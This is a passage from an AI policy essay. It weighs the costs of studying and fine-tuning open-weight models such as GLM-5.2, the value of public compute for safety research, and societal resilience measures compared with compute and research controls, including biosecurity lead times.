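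Researchers can inspect a large model without being able to train a rival to it. Running GLM-5.2 on ten rented H100s for 1,000 hours to study how it behaves costs about $30,000. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens to see whether its safeguards survive takes about 170 chip-hours by the formula, or $500. The actual cost might be several times higher, because fine-tuning such a large model needs many more chips and uses them less efficiently, but an ordinary research grant could still cover it.

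Studying how a behaviour develops during training costs more, since the researcher needs intermediate checkpoints or has to train models from scratch. Training a hundred versions of the billion-parameter model would cost about $25,000. Training ten versions of the 7-billion-parameter model would cost $1.75 million in rented computing, which most groups can't afford, but would take only about two and a half days on all of Horizon. Public machines can therefore make a large difference to safety research of this size, although a behaviour may appear only in much larger models.

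Even with unlimited free computing, outsiders can't inspect a closed frontier model's parameters or earlier checkpoints unless the developer agrees or a law requires it. A developer could let vetted researchers examine a model on its own computers without publishing the weights. This would avoid the main drawback of open release, which is that everyone else gets the model too and nobody can take it back.

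### Restriction and resilience

If dangerous capabilities become widely available within a year, it may be better to focus mostly on making attacks fail. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This means fixing software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and having backups for when systems fail. These measures help whoever the attacker is, and they protect against attacks that use models people have already downloaded.

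An open-weight model can work through a long simulated cyberattack for under $50, which supports this view. Limits on training can't stop anyone from running an open-weight model that already exists, and ten chips are hard to police.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy agrees that restricting compute may not be enough once modest budgets can buy powerful models, but suggests that governments may need to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well. That seems harder to enforce than chip controls, because a departing employee can remember an algorithm, while a data centre needs a building and a power supply. Controls on research would also restrict the outside researchers who check the leading developers' work.

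The leading developers still have more compute than others, an advantage that doesn't spread when someone publishes a model. At $30 an hour for each copy, $1 million pays for about 46 copies of GLM-5.2 for a month. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have run well over 100,000 copies. If large developers and governments used even a small part of that capacity to find flaws in widely used software, they could search far more code than most attackers. But every hospital and water company would then have to install the fixes, and four to ten months may not be long enough. Export controls or a delayed release could give them more time, but would also do some harm to legitimate users.

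Defence is harder in biology, where Pilz and colleagues expect attackers to have a large advantage even against defenders with better models. Vaccines, DNA screening and disease surveillance can take years to put in place. Once a frontier developer reports a dangerous biological capability, governments will probably have less than a year before other people can download a model that has it, so they need to start on those defences before any such report.
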